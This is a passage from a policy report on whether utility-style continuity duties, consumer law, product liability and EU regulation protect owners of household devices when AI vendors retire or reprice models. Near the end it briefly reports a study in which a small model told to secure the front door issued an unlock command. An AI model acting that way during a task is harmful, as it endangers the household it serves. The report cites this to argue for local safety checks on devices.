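In many countries, electricity, water and telephone companies cannot stop serving homes just because the business becomes unattractive. They have a continuity duty, a legal duty to keep supplying a service or to follow a set procedure before ending it. This duty applies while the service is still running, whereas consumer law mostly gives the buyer of a connected device some money back after the device loses a function.

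The telecoms examples are the most similar to household AI. Makers of home alarms built products that relied on another company's phone network, much as the thermostat's maker relies on another company's model. Some of those networks have since closed.

### What the duties require

A company with a duty to serve must accept any customer in its area, including those who are expensive to reach. Since 2020, UK households without decent broadband have been able to ask BT, the former state telephone company, for a connection of at least 10 megabits per second. BT must cover up to £3,400 of the construction cost, and the household pays anything above that. An AI vendor can choose its customers, and Anthropic's standard terms let the company drop a customer for any reason with 30 days' notice.

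Regulators also control prices. An electricity company in New York must publish a proposed increase and give the state's utility regulator 30 days' notice. The regulator can then suspend the increase for 120 days, and then for another six months, while it examines the company's costs, so a contested increase can take about eleven months. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, a price increase took effect 14 days after OpenAI posted it.

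Before disconnecting a home over an unpaid bill, a New York electricity company must wait until the payment is 20 days late, send a final notice and wait another 15 days. Water companies in England and Wales may not disconnect homes for debt, under a ban Parliament passed in 1999.

People who rely on medical equipment get more time. If a doctor certifies that losing electricity would seriously endanger someone in a New York home, the company must keep the power on for 30 days, and the household can apply to renew the certificate. For life-support equipment, the protection lasts until the regulator ends it. In both cases, the household still owes its unpaid bills.

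A company may need permission to end a service. Section 214 of the US Communications Act requires a telephone company to get approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, before it discontinues a landline service. Under the FCC's long-standing procedure, an application generally counted as approved after 31 days, or 60 for a dominant company, unless the FCC intervened. This requirement is modest, but it gives customers a chance to object before they lose service.

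The last of these duties applies when a company fails. In Britain the energy regulator, Ofgem, appoints another supplier to take over the failed company's customers. Their electricity stays on and they keep any credit on their accounts, though they may pay a higher price. Almost thirty suppliers failed in 2021 and early 2022. The National Audit Office put the cost at about £2.7 billion, or £94 per household, which customers in general paid through their bills.

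Such a transfer is simple because electricity is the same whoever sells it, and the new supplier uses the existing wires and meter. Moving the owners of Moxie robots to another company would have been harder, because the robots were built to use only Embodied's server.

### Permission to close California's copper lines

Continuity duties can weaken as a network ages. California has a "carrier of last resort" rule, under which a designated company must offer basic phone service to everyone in its territory. AT&T asked the state to release it from this duty. AARP, which represents older Americans, objected that about 580,000 customers, mostly in rural areas, would lose landline service and that some could be unable to make emergency calls. The regulator rejected the request in 2024.

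In March 2026 the FCC simplified its procedure for ending old phone services and concluded that it could override conflicting state rules. The order, summarized in the Federal Register (2026), still requires federal permission but gives companies blanket approval to stop selling old voice services to new customers while they continue to serve existing ones. AT&T petitioned the FCC in May to declare that California's rules could not delay it, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Seeks Comment on AT&T's Petition for Preemption* (2026).

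On November 20, the FCC allowed AT&T to go ahead with its plan at more than 184,000 locations. *FCC Preempts California Copper Retirement Rules* (Neenan, 2026) explains that California had blocked the plan because the state sets stricter standards for what counts as a replacement service. According to *California Mulling its Options After FCC Partially Blocks State Copper Rules* (Neenan, 2026), California had sued the FCC in June over the agency's claimed power to override state rules, and three days after the decision the state was considering its next step.

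In the same proceeding, the alarm industry complained that companies would now announce network changes only on their own websites or in trade channels, where fewer people would see them. The FCC replied in its order that the notice rules existed to help competing phone companies and had never required anyone to tell end users, although companies usually do. The owner of an alarm on a copper line is in much the same position as a patient who depends on a hospital to pass on a warning about a medical device.

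### The 3G closure in the United States

In 2022, AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon closed their 3G mobile networks to make room for newer ones. Many home alarms and medical alert buttons had 3G radios that a software update could not convert to 4G, so someone had to replace the unit in each home. The household usually had a contract with an alarm company but none with the mobile carrier for the alarm's connection, so this was effectively an embedded arrangement.

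In May 2021, the Alarm Industry Communications Committee, a trade group, asked the FCC to make AT&T keep its 3G data service until December 31, 2022, instead of closing it in February 2022 as planned. According to the Free State Foundation (2021), a think tank that opposed the delay, AT&T had given three years' notice and replied that manufacturers had had ample time to upgrade their customers.

The legal dispute was over whether anyone had a duty to continue service. The Congressional Research Service's *Decommissioning 3G Networks* (2022) explains that the FCC had chosen not to apply section 214 to wireless services, so AT&T needed no permission. AICC argued that the FCC could still step in because Congress had created it partly to promote safety of life and property. AT&T replied that a data link for an alarm is not a common carrier service, meaning one that a company must offer to the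 public on fair terms. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, pointed to the FCC's separate power to stop unreasonable practices by phone companies.

The FCC never ordered AT&T to delay its 3G shutdown. Communications Daily's *FCC Unlikely to Delay AT&T 3G Sunset, but Devices Can Roam* (2022) reports that FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel indicated days beforehand that a delay was unlikely, but that the agency persuaded AT&T to let alarms and similar devices use T-Mobile's 3G network. Fierce Network's *T-Mobile roaming won’t save alarm industry from AT&T’s 3G shutdown* reports that AICC told the FCC this was not enough and asked again for a delay.

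The substitute worked only for devices that had an AT&T SIM card on one particular management platform, had the right roaming settings and were in homes within T-Mobile's coverage. T-Mobile was also due to close its own 3G network on July 1. The alarm industry's *AT&T 3G Sunset Update* estimated that the arrangement could keep several hundred thousand alarm systems connected. The industry still had 1.5 million to 2 million customers to upgrade in early 2022, so the arrangement probably didn't help most of them.

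A delay until December would probably have been long enough to upgrade nearly all the remaining customers. Close to 6 million customers had needed an upgrade at the end of 2020, so the industry had been upgrading roughly a third of a million a month. At that pace it needed about five more months, though the last customers are usually the hardest to reach. The delay would also have rewarded alarm companies that had started late, and hurt AT&T and customers waiting for a faster network.

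### Telecare alarms and the UK's digital phone lines

About two million people in the UK, many of them old or disabled, use telecare. They press a button, often on a pendant, to call a monitoring center or a carer, traditionally over the landline. In November 2017, BT announced that it would close the analogue phone network by the end of 2025 and move customers to digital lines, which run over the internet. Some telecare alarms do not work properly on a digital line. The old copper line carried its own power, but an internet router needs mains power, so the new line also stops working in a power cut unless it has a backup battery.

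In late 2023, some telecare users' alarms failed when they pressed the button. Whittingdale, the telecoms minister at the time, called this "completely unacceptable" and asked phone companies to pause forced migrations, in which they move customers who have not responded to their letters. The companies signed a charter on December 18. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *New measures to better protect vulnerable customers agreed with Telecoms firms*, they promised not to move any telecare user until someone had confirmed that the user's alarm was compatible and working.

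Virgin Media had reported several of the serious incidents to Ofcom, the telecoms regulator. Ofcom (2025) found that between August 2022 and December 2023 the company had failed to identify telecare customers properly. It had also disconnected those who did not respond, despite knowing the danger, which left their alarms unable to reach the monitoring center while the line was off. Ofcom fined it £23.8 million, reduced from £34 million because it admitted liability and settled. The company later contacted 42,991 telecare customers to help them move, but neither it nor Ofcom has given an exact number of people put at risk, according to the BBC's *Virgin Media fined £24m for leaving vulnerable customers 'at risk of harm'*.

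The rule that Virgin Media broke would be easy to copy. It requires a phone company to publish a policy for treating vulnerable customers fairly and to follow it, which makes the company's promises enforceable. When OpenAI gave developers less notice of a model's retirement than its policy promised, they had no comparable regulator to turn to.

Phone companies have since resumed forced migrations under a checklist. The current version, *Telecoms Modernisation* (2026), commits them to do the following before or during a move:

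- explain their safety plans to the minister or to officials
- contact customers well in advance, if possible in at least two ways, give the date and ask whether they use telecare
- try to get lists of telecare users from every local authority they serve, and check whether a line has ever called an alarm center
- offer a free engineer's visit, where appropriate, to customers who need extra help
- where they supply a backup such as a battery, make it last longer than the one hour that Ofcom requires
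- begin with a small group of people who are unlikely to come to harm
- restore a vulnerable customer's phone line as a priority if the line or the alarm fails after the move, where that is technically possible.

The UK's analogue phone network is now due to close on January 31, 2027. *Openreach warn 1 million analogue UK phone lines yet to make digital* (Jackson, 2026) reports that about 1 million lines were still on the network at the end of October, down from 1.5 million in July, and that the operator has ruled out another delay. At that pace, half a million lines or more will remain at the deadline. An undated survey in the Local Government Association's *Digital switchover* found that 13 of 63 councils that provide telecare had upgraded fewer than half of their alarms, or none.

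Openreach, the BT company that runs the lines, will move households that miss the deadline to a temporary emergency voice service, so they will not lose phone service that day. *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Openreach will charge phone companies £35 a month before tax for the basic version. The high price is meant to push the companies to finish moving customers off analogue lines.

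Keeping the old network for longer would also have been unsafe. Reported incidents on it rose by 45% in 2024, and engineers now take spare parts from sections that have already closed, according to the government's *Moving landlines to digital technologies*. The British rules were therefore meant to keep the alarm working, and they never guaranteed anyone a copper line.

### What justified these duties

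The usual justification for a duty to serve starts with monopoly. A second set of water pipes or power lines in the same street would be expensive and add little, so one company normally serves each area. Without price limits or a duty to serve, that company could charge almost anything or refuse customers who were expensive to reach.

But states have sometimes regulated businesses that had competitors. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court upheld maximum prices for grain storage in Chicago, where nine firms controlled fourteen large warehouses and agreed on their prices each year. Farmers and traders had little choice but to use them. The court held that private property used in this way was "affected with a public interest" and that the state could regulate it.

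The second reason is that households need these services. A home without water quickly becomes unhealthy, and a failed alarm can leave someone lying on the floor all night. Switching is also hard, because a household that has wired its home or fitted an alarm for one network cannot replace that equipment in a week. The company also usually got something in return for its duties. A public franchise might give it an exclusive territory, the right to dig up streets or the power to run lines across private land.

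These reasons can be turned into four questions about any service:

1. Does the household, or the company that supplies it, have only one realistic source?
2. Would a sudden stop endanger someone's health, safety or ability to live at home?
3. Would replacing the service take longer than the notice, or cost more than the user can bear?
4. Has the state given the supplier a privilege that its rivals do not have?

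The first and third questions need separate answers for the household and the device maker, because the household may have no alternative even when the maker has many.

| Service | Realistic sources | Danger if it stops | Difficulty of replacing it | Public privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | One network in each area | High | Very high | Streets and exclusive territory |
| Analogue line for a telecare alarm | Usually one | High | High; the alarm may need replacing | Streets and former state monopoly |
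| 3G link for a home alarm | Three carriers, but each alarm used one | High for medical alerts | High; the alarm needs a new radio | Licensed radio spectrum |
| AI model for the thermostat | Several for the maker, one for the owner | Usually low | Low for the maker, high for the owner | No exclusive right |
| AI model for the walking stick | Several for the maker, one for the owner | High while the owner is walking | Moderate for the maker, high for the owner | No exclusive right |

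### How replaceable is an AI model?

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon already supply models for devices in the home, and there are other model suppliers. Unlike a water company, these companies can face competition from newcomers. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman recounts how the small Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the American leaders with a model that matched or exceeded theirs using a fraction of the resources.

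Device makers do switch, as WeWALK did with the assistant in its cane. Prices have also fallen, which is unusual under an unregulated monopoly.

Changing a model is also much cheaper than changing a radio. At the engineering cost assumed earlier, one change costs a maker of 10,000 thermostats $1.50 per thermostat, and nobody has to visit a home. But makers need time to change a model, and 60 days is tight for a walking stick whose mistakes can cause a fall. AT&T's three years' notice was not enough for every alarm, though nearly all of that time went to finding customers and replacing hardware.

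In an embedded arrangement, only the maker can change the model, so if any company has a monopoly over the household, it is the maker. On this test, there is a better basis for placing a continuity duty for household AI on the device maker than on the AI vendor. Even the thermostat maker's duty would rest mostly on switching costs, since the heating can run without AI. The walking stick also meets the necessity condition.

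However, having many vendors may protect households less than it seems to. Rival models can depend on the same few chip makers and cloud companies, so one failure or price increase can affect several of them. The fault at Amazon's data centers in October 2025 stopped services from many otherwise unrelated companies.

### The case for treating AI as a utility

Two American law professors, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, make the most developed case for borrowing from utility law in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the AI industry into layers, from chips and cloud computing up to models and the applications built on them. They find that several layers are highly concentrated and trace this to the technology, because advanced chips and large data centers require investments so large that few companies can make them.

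An earlier policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023), warns that concentration can not only raise prices but also hold back innovation, harm users further down the chain, and threaten national security and resilience. Its remedies come from the law of railways, telephones and banks as well as from ordinary competition law. They include keeping a company out of neighboring layers of the AI supply chain, requiring it to serve all customers on equal terms, and setting up public alternatives to private services.

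Google makes thermostats and speakers, and it also sells Gemini to companies that could make competing devices. It could give its own devices the newest model first or charge them less than any rival. This report has no evidence that Google has done either. An equal-treatment rule would protect rivals, and a rule separating the two businesses would remove Google's incentive to favor its own devices.

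Equal treatment would do less for owners whose model is about to be retired, because a vendor that retires a model for every customer on the same day has treated them all equally. Keeping the service going would require a different utility rule, such as one that makes vendors get permission before withdrawing a model. A public alternative might help more, because a publicly run model could take over from a failed vendor, as a supplier of last resort does. It would still need access to the devices.

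Supporters can fairly reply that regulation should not wait until the danger is obvious. Almost nobody would have called mobile data links a necessity when alarm companies began using them. By the time the 3G networks closed, millions of homes relied on these links, and the FCC had already given up the rule that would have required permission to close the networks.

### The case against

A duty to keep an old service running can be very expensive. FCC chairman Brendan Carr, defending the 2026 order, cited one phone company that reports spending about $6 billion a year on copper lines for a shrinking number of customers (*Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*). The company has an interest in reporting a high figure, but an old service still needs engineers and spare parts, and the cost of serving each customer rises as others leave.

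Old services also occupy capacity that newer ones could use. The Free State Foundation points out that AT&T's 3G devices used only about 4% of that network's capacity, yet they tied up radio spectrum that AT&T wanted for 5G. Similarly, a duty to keep every old AI model available would leave expensive processors mostly idle in order to serve a few thousand thermostats.

A law that required the thermostat's maker to keep using GPT-4o might not even have helped the owner. At its late 2024 price, GPT-4o costs 24 times as much to use as GPT-6 Luna, and the maker would have looked for a way to pass on the cost. The household needs the thermostat to choose a sensible temperature, whichever model it uses.

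Utility rules can also protect the companies they regulate. A large vendor could afford lawyers, reserve capacity and ten-year commitments, while a newcomer like DeepSeek might refuse to serve household devices. The rules would then reduce the competition that now makes models easy to replace. Prices might also fall more slowly if vendors had to apply for approval of each cut.

These objections are strong against a duty to preserve a particular model, and against price control in a market where prices are falling. They are much weaker against the kind of duty the UK placed on phone companies, which may close the old network only after finding the people in danger and checking that their alarms will work. Finding those people is difficult. Virgin Media had its customers' names and addresses and still missed many telecare users. An AI vendor usually knows only the device maker's account, so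 it cannot tell which requests come from a blind person crossing a road unless the maker passes on that information, and many users would rather it did not.

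## Do any of these duties bind the AI vendor?

No known law in the EU, the UK or the United States requires an AI vendor to keep a model running for household devices. Vendors have some narrower duties, which depend mainly on whether the owner has a contract with them. In a direct arrangement, the vendor is a business dealing with a consumer. In an embedded arrangement, most duties fall on the shop or the device maker. The main exception is the EU's new law on defective products, which can make a vendor pay if its model helps cause an injury.

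### The Microsoft Copilot case

The best test of a vendor's duties to its own household customers comes from Australia. It concerns office software, but the customers contract with the company that runs the AI, as device owners would in a direct arrangement. On October 31, 2024, Microsoft announced that it was adding Copilot, its AI assistant, to Australian home subscriptions to Microsoft 365 and would raise the price at each customer's next renewal. The annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan.

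About 2.7 million customers had automatic renewal switched on. Microsoft emailed them at least 30 days before renewal and again a week before. According to the *Concise Statement* (2025) that the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) filed to open its court case, these emails offered customers a choice between accepting Copilot at the higher price and cancelling.

Customers could also choose a "Classic" plan, which kept the old features at the old price, without Copilot. To find it, they had to click "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*, consumers alerted the regulator after some came across the plan while cancelling.

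The ACCC sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary on October 27, 2025. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft misled customers by telling them that they had to accept Copilot, had to pay more, and had only two options. It also alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the Classic plan because it knew many customers were sceptical of Copilot.

Microsoft apologized ten days later. It offered refunds to customers who switched back to a Classic plan before the end of 2025, covering payments since November 30, 2024, as InDaily's *Microsoft apologises, offers refunds to nearly 3 million Aussies* (2025) reported. It is still fighting the case. Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), an Australian law firm's analysis of Microsoft's defence, describes three main arguments:

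- People who subscribe to software expect it to change, so Copilot was a normal improvement and not a separate product.
- The Classic plan was a temporary offer to keep customers who were about to leave, and Microsoft would eventually discontinue it.
- The emails told customers where to manage their subscriptions, and Microsoft mentioned the Classic plan in online articles in January 2025.

The law firm Maddocks expects Microsoft to have difficulty defending itself. A message that lists a customer's choices but omits a cheaper one can mislead even if the company mentions that choice elsewhere. The firm thinks the Classic plan being temporary could affect the remedy, but probably not whether Microsoft broke the law.

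No judgment appears to have been published by early December 2026. If all 2.7 million customers had paid an extra A$40 to A$50 for one year, the total would have been A$108 million to A$135 million. The real loss is smaller, because some customers wanted Copilot and others got refunds. The maximum penalty for each breach is A$50 million or three times the benefit Microsoft gained, whichever is greater. If the court cannot determine the benefit, the limit is based on turnover.

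Regulators elsewhere disagree about whether to investigate the price change. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened an investigation in June and suggested that Microsoft's conduct might also count as an aggressive practice. New Zealand's regulator declined to investigate a complaint from Consumer NZ, a consumer organization. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a case on July 27, and its next update is due by the end of the year, according to the CMA's *Microsoft* (2026). British customers pay £84.99 a year for the Personal plan with Copilot and £59.99 for the Classic version, according to *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026).

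The CMA is relying on older consumer law. The UK's new subscription rules have been delayed again and are not due until spring 2027, according to TLT's *CMA launch consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions*.

Morrissey, Mellifont and Kyung, lawyers who wrote about the Australian case, see Copilot as part of a wider trend of companies making money from AI through existing subscriptions. Google and Amazon also sell household AI as part of a subscription, so a ruling against Microsoft would give them a reason to show customers every available plan before raising prices.

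The ACCC's case is about what Microsoft told people, and it would not require any company to keep an old plan. The ACCC warns customers that the options and prices are "entirely in Microsoft's control" and could change at any time. If Microsoft had announced that it was abolishing the cheaper plan, these three allegations would have had no basis.

### An owner with an API account

A household that connects its thermostat to its own API account is less clearly protected than a Microsoft 365 subscriber. Anthropic's terms for API customers exclude consumer use. But EU consumer law defines a consumer by the purpose of the purchase, and someone who buys model access only to control the heating at home is acting for private purposes.

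The vendor could reply that the owner posed as a business customer by accepting those terms. In *Gruber* (2005), the EU's Court of Justice left room for a similar argument about people who appear to the other side to be buying for business. But that case concerned which country's courts could hear a dispute, so it doesn't settle whether the owner keeps other consumer rights.

If the owner does count as a consumer, the vendor must give a valid reason for harmful changes and fair notice of them, and the owner may leave without penalty. The right to leave adds little under metered access, because the owner can already stop paying at any time. The law on unfair terms is more useful, because it could invalidate a clause that lets the vendor raise prices without giving reasons, or one that limits damages to a year's fees.

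None of this makes the vendor responsible for the thermostat, which the owner bought from a shop and chose to connect to the model. If the vendor shuts down the model after proper notice, the owner can usually expect a refund of unused credit but no compensation for the device.

### Can the shop pass the bill to the vendor?

In an embedded arrangement, the household's claim is normally against the shop. If a German household's €250 thermostat loses its AI in month 30 and the shop refunds €187.50, Article 18 of the Sale of Goods Directive entitles the shop to claim against the company in the supply chain whose act or omission caused the problem. Article 20 of the Digital Content Directive gives a similar right to a maker that sells the AI as a separate subscription.

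Both directives leave the details to national law, including which company the business can sue. The Sale of Goods Directive also lets businesses agree on their own terms, unless national law restricts them.

In Germany, the shop can claim from the company that sold it the thermostat, and each company in the chain can claim from its own supplier, back to the maker. The AI vendor never sold a thermostat, so the maker can't pass the claim on in this way and has to rely on its contract with the vendor. If the vendor gave the promised notice before retiring the model, it kept to that contract and owes the maker nothing.

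A maker that sells a separate subscription has a somewhat better claim against the vendor. German law lets it recover its costs from the business that undertook to supply it with the digital service, and the supplier cannot exclude this claim in advance. But the claim applies only if the supplier failed to provide something it owed, and a vendor's standard terms don't promise access to a model after its retirement date. The contract may also choose another country's law.

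Even if the maker won a claim for breach of contract, it could recover far less than it lost. If all 10,000 owners of this thermostat returned it for a refund of €187.50 each, the maker would owe €1.875 million. Under the usual limit of one year's fees, a maker using GPT-6 Luna could recover about $27,400.

### Liability when someone gets hurt

An injured person can claim directly against the vendor in some cases. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that a company was careless.

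The European Union's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It also counts a digital service as a component if the product needs the service for one of its functions and the maker supplies it or agrees to its supply. One of its examples is a voice assistant that controls other products.

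If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the injured person can claim full compensation from the maker of either the product or the component. A model that a maker builds into a walking stick seems to be a component under the directive's definitions. The vendor could object that it supplied only a model, which the maker turned into an AI system, but the directive's broad definition of software makes that objection fairly weak.

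Suppose the stick's owner falls down a flight of steps. The vendor's liability depends on what went wrong:

- **The model missed the steps.** If a new version described the path as clear, the owner could claim from both companies. The vendor would escape liability if it proved that the defect came from the stick's design or the maker's instructions, for instance because the maker had limited every description to five words.
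- **The model had closed.** If the vendor retired the model and the stick went silent without warning, the maker would probably be liable for a design that failed dangerously. The vendor would argue that it had announced the date and that a program which no longer runs cannot be a defective component. This argument is plausible, and no court has ruled on it under the new directive.

Under the directive, a product that depends on an internet connection and becomes unsafe when the connection drops can be defective, even though the maker does not control the internet provider. By the same reasoning, a maker could hardly claim that it had no need to prepare for the loss of a model with a published retirement date.

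Someone who has only the broken stick would struggle to prove how a model made a mistake, so a court can order the companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the model works.

These rules matter most when the maker has gone out of business, because an injured customer of a company like Embodied could instead claim from a large AI vendor whose model was defective. The vendor's contract with the maker cannot limit that claim. The contract might still limit how much a solvent maker could recover from the vendor after compensating the customer, because the directive leaves claims between companies to national law. A small software company may also agree with the maker in advance that the maker will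 not claim from it at all.

The main limitation is that the directive covers only certain kinds of loss: death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to other property and the loss of private data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and purely financial losses. If the thermostat fails in January and the pipes burst, its owner can claim for the flooded kitchen but not for the thermostat. The lock's owner can't claim anything for losing voice control.

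A stick that its maker placed on the EU market before December 9, 2026 normally stays under the old 1985 directive, even if someone buys it later. Changing its AI model could bring it under the new rules if the change counts as a "substantial modification". Such a modification generally has to increase the danger and alter the product's original performance or purpose in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee. An ordinary change to a newer model probably would not qualify.

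In a direct arrangement, responsibility can shift toward the vendor. The device's maker does not consent to a connection just by making it technically possible. If a household connects a device to a model of its own choice and the model causes an injury, it may be more appropriate to sue the vendor than the maker.

### The Data Act makes it easier to leave

Since September 12, 2025, the EU's Data Act has regulated switching between "data processing services", which give customers network access to shared computing resources that they can expand or reduce as needed. Rented cloud servers clearly qualify.

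A model API probably qualifies too. The maker shares computers with other customers and gets more or less processing as its needs change, and the Act's introduction explicitly includes software delivered as a service. The vendor could argue that the definition requires "configurable" resources, while a maker buys finished answers and has no say in how the computers are set up. No court is known to have decided this.

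If the rules apply, the vendor may not demand more than two months' notice from a maker that wants to switch. The vendor normally has 30 days to complete the move and must hand over the maker's exportable data. From January 12, 2027, it may not charge for the switch. The maker could take its stored prompts and the examples it used to adapt a model, but not the model's weights, because the Act lets a vendor keep its trade secrets and intellectual property.

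The vendor must also keep providing the service during the move. This amounts to a continuity duty, but it ends with the transition and covers only what the contract promises. A maker that learned of a model's retirement and immediately asked to switch vendors could insist on continued access to the API, but probably not to the retiring model, since the contract allows the vendor to close it.

The Act offers only a modest benefit to a thermostat maker, which stores little data with the vendor. The Act also doesn't require anyone to pay for the weeks the maker needs to test another model.

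### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not require vendors to keep a model available for any minimum period. Companies that supply general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Google, must tell device makers what the model can do and how to integrate it. They must also disclose its release date, but they need not give a retirement date. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against attacks.

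Further duties apply if the walking stick counts as a "high-risk" AI system. That depends largely on whether EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess the stick, and many lower-risk devices need no such assessment. If it is high-risk, the company responsible for the finished system, usually the stick's maker, must ensure that it is robust against errors and faults. The Act mentions backup plans as one possible solution.

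The maker of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of its AI components that covers the information and technical help the maker needs to comply with the Act. When negotiating this agreement, the maker could ask for a year's notice before a model is retired, but the Act doesn't entitle it to that notice.

If anything, the Act makes sudden withdrawal more likely, because the European Commission can ask a vendor to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where necessary. A vendor that complied could not guarantee that every device would keep its model.

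### Could the FTC reach a vendor?

In the United States, the FTC can act against a company that has no contract with the consumers it harms. *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) concerned a website that created and delivered checks without properly verifying that its users controlled the bank accounts. Fraudsters used the website to take money from people who had never dealt with it. An appeals court held the company responsible for an unfair practice because its own conduct had foreseeably contributed to the harm.

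By analogy, the FTC could investigate a vendor that cut off access to its model without notice, knowing that the model was guiding blind pedestrians. The injury could be serious, the pedestrians could not avoid it, and saving a few weeks of computing costs would be a poor justification. The vendor's knowledge would also make the harm easier to foresee.

A vendor that gave the maker six months' notice would have a good defence. The maker would have had time to change models or warn its customers, and its failure to do either would look like the main cause of the injury. The vendor could also cite the benefit of freeing processors for newer models. For the lock and the thermostat, the injury to each household might be too small to interest the agency, though small losses across many households can count as substantial.

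The FTC could also act on a vendor's broken promises to device makers, since it has treated small businesses as consumers in earlier cases. A start-up that chose a model because the vendor promised six months' notice, and then got three, could complain that the promise was deceptive. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4.1 fits this example. The FTC would still have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers, and OpenAI could argue that its documentation had always been subject to change. No FTC case of this kind against an AI vendor is known.

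### Should vendors have a duty of their own?

One argument for extending the law to AI vendors is that the vendor decides when to shut down a model, and neither the household nor a small maker can influence that decision. Another is that the vendor can spread the cost of keeping a model available longer across all its customers, while each maker has to pay separately to replace it.

OpenAI sets the deadline when it shuts down a model, but the thermostat's maker decides how to respond. The vendor's control over dates is therefore a good reason to regulate the notice it gives, but a weaker reason to make it responsible for the thermostat.

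Whether spreading the cost makes sense depends on how many makers use the model. Suppose a vendor releases a new small model every 14 months and needs eight processors, at $3 an hour each, to keep one available. If it kept each model for 28 months instead of 14, it would always have one extra model in service, at about $210,000 a year.

A maker could then skip every second model and change four times in ten years instead of eight. At $15,000 per change, it would save an average of $6,000 a year. The longer life would pay for itself if about 35 makers did this. The processor figures are assumptions, and a large model would need many more processors. On these figures, a longer life may be worthwhile for a popular small model but wasteful for one that only three makers still use. Those three could pay for dedicated capacity if the vendor offers it at a price they can afford.

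Vendors can reasonably object that they neither choose nor know what their models do in people's homes. This is true for most small API customers, but not for Anthropic's work for Alexa+, which Amazon has announced publicly. A small maker could also tell the vendor that its product guides blind people without revealing their identities. The vendor could then refuse the maker or charge it more, which might leave makers of walking aids with fewer suppliers. That risk is a good reason to keep any additional duty light.

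Another objection is that makers can switch to a different model. This is convincing for the thermostat, but less so for the walking stick, whose maker needs more time for safety tests. If a maker has gone out of business, nobody is left to switch models, but a duty on the vendor would not help much then either. Moxie and the AI Pin, for example, needed someone to pay for the model and run the server between it and the device.

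The most serious objection to a fixed period of availability is that a vendor may need to withdraw an unsafe model quickly. If a model began telling blind users that a busy road was clear, keeping it for another six months would be worse than withdrawing it that day. A safety exception, like the one in OpenAI's retirement policy, answers this objection. The vendor should have to give its reason for using the exception, or it could pass off a cost saving as a safety measure. The stick also needs to announce aloud that its vision system has stopped working, because an untested emergency replacement could be as dangerous as the model it replaced.

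These arguments support requiring vendors to keep to the notice they publish for retiring models, with an exception for safety, but not requiring them to preserve particular models for ten years. The maker is in a better position to keep the device working, because it designed the device and knows what happens when the model stops responding. No household device is known to have lost its core function because an AI vendor retired a model, so a costly duty would be hard to justify on present evidence. A notice duty costs little enough to justify introducing it before such a case occurs.

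### The duties applied to the three owners

All three owners have embedded arrangements. The table assumes that the owners bought the lock and the thermostat from a shop and the stick from its maker. The rows marked EU apply to purchases there, and the last row applies to the United States.

| Duty | Bound party | Gap | Lock | Thermostat | Walking stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest about prices and options | The business dealing with the owner; the vendor only in a direct arrangement | An honest business can still end the service | Clear information about a new fee | Clear information about a new fee | Clear information about a new fee |
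| Keep the goods as sold (EU) | Shop, or the maker if it sells directly | No claim against the vendor; the period is uncertain after two years | Probably a price reduction | Price reduction or refund | Probably a refund |
| Reimburse the seller (EU) | Earlier suppliers; the vendor usually only for breach of contract | Notice and limits on damages protect the vendor | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |
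| Pay for injury and damage (EU) | Maker; also the vendor if its model was defective | Lost functions do not count | Nothing for lost voice control | Burst pipes, but not the thermostat | Injuries from a fall |
| Help customers switch (EU Data Act) | Vendor, if a model API counts | The retiring model can still close | Depends on the maker switching | Depends on the maker switching | Depends on the maker switching |
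| Document models and manage risks (EU AI Act) | Vendor; also the maker of a high-risk system | No minimum period of availability | No right to the model | No right to the model | Perhaps a backup, if high-risk |
| Avoid unfair and deceptive practices (US) | Maker, and possibly the vendor | Only the FTC can enforce section 5, and no case against a vendor is known | Action unlikely | Possible action against the maker | Possible action against both |

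## What would keep a device working when its AI service changes or ends?

No law gives the three owners a right to an AI model for as long as their devices last, so what they keep depends largely on choices the maker made before the first sale. A device that does its main job without a remote model will keep working through almost anything the AI vendor does. Contracts, funds and rules can protect some of the remaining functions, provided someone has the money and the software to keep them running.

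### A local fallback for each device

A local fallback lets a device keep its core function without any remote service. Consumer Reports' *Longevity By Design* (2025) recommends that manufacturers define a product's core functions and make them work without the internet or an app. It also recommends that they tell buyers at the point of sale what they will lose when support ends.

The lock needs to store its codes and check them itself. The owner must also be able to add and delete codes at the keypad, or a former tenant's code could keep working forever after the server closes. The AI model should never be able to move the bolt unless the lock's own software has checked the command. In *Trail*, Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026) gave three small models the request "good night, secure the front door", and the largest produced a command to unlock the door, followed by one to lock it. The lock's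 software can prevent this by requiring a code before it unlocks.

The thermostat's fallback can work in four steps:

1. The thermostat waits a few seconds for an answer from the model.
2. If no valid answer arrives, it keeps the current setting.
3. If several requests in a row fail, it switches to a weekly schedule stored inside it.
4. At all times it stays between a minimum that protects the pipes and a safe maximum.

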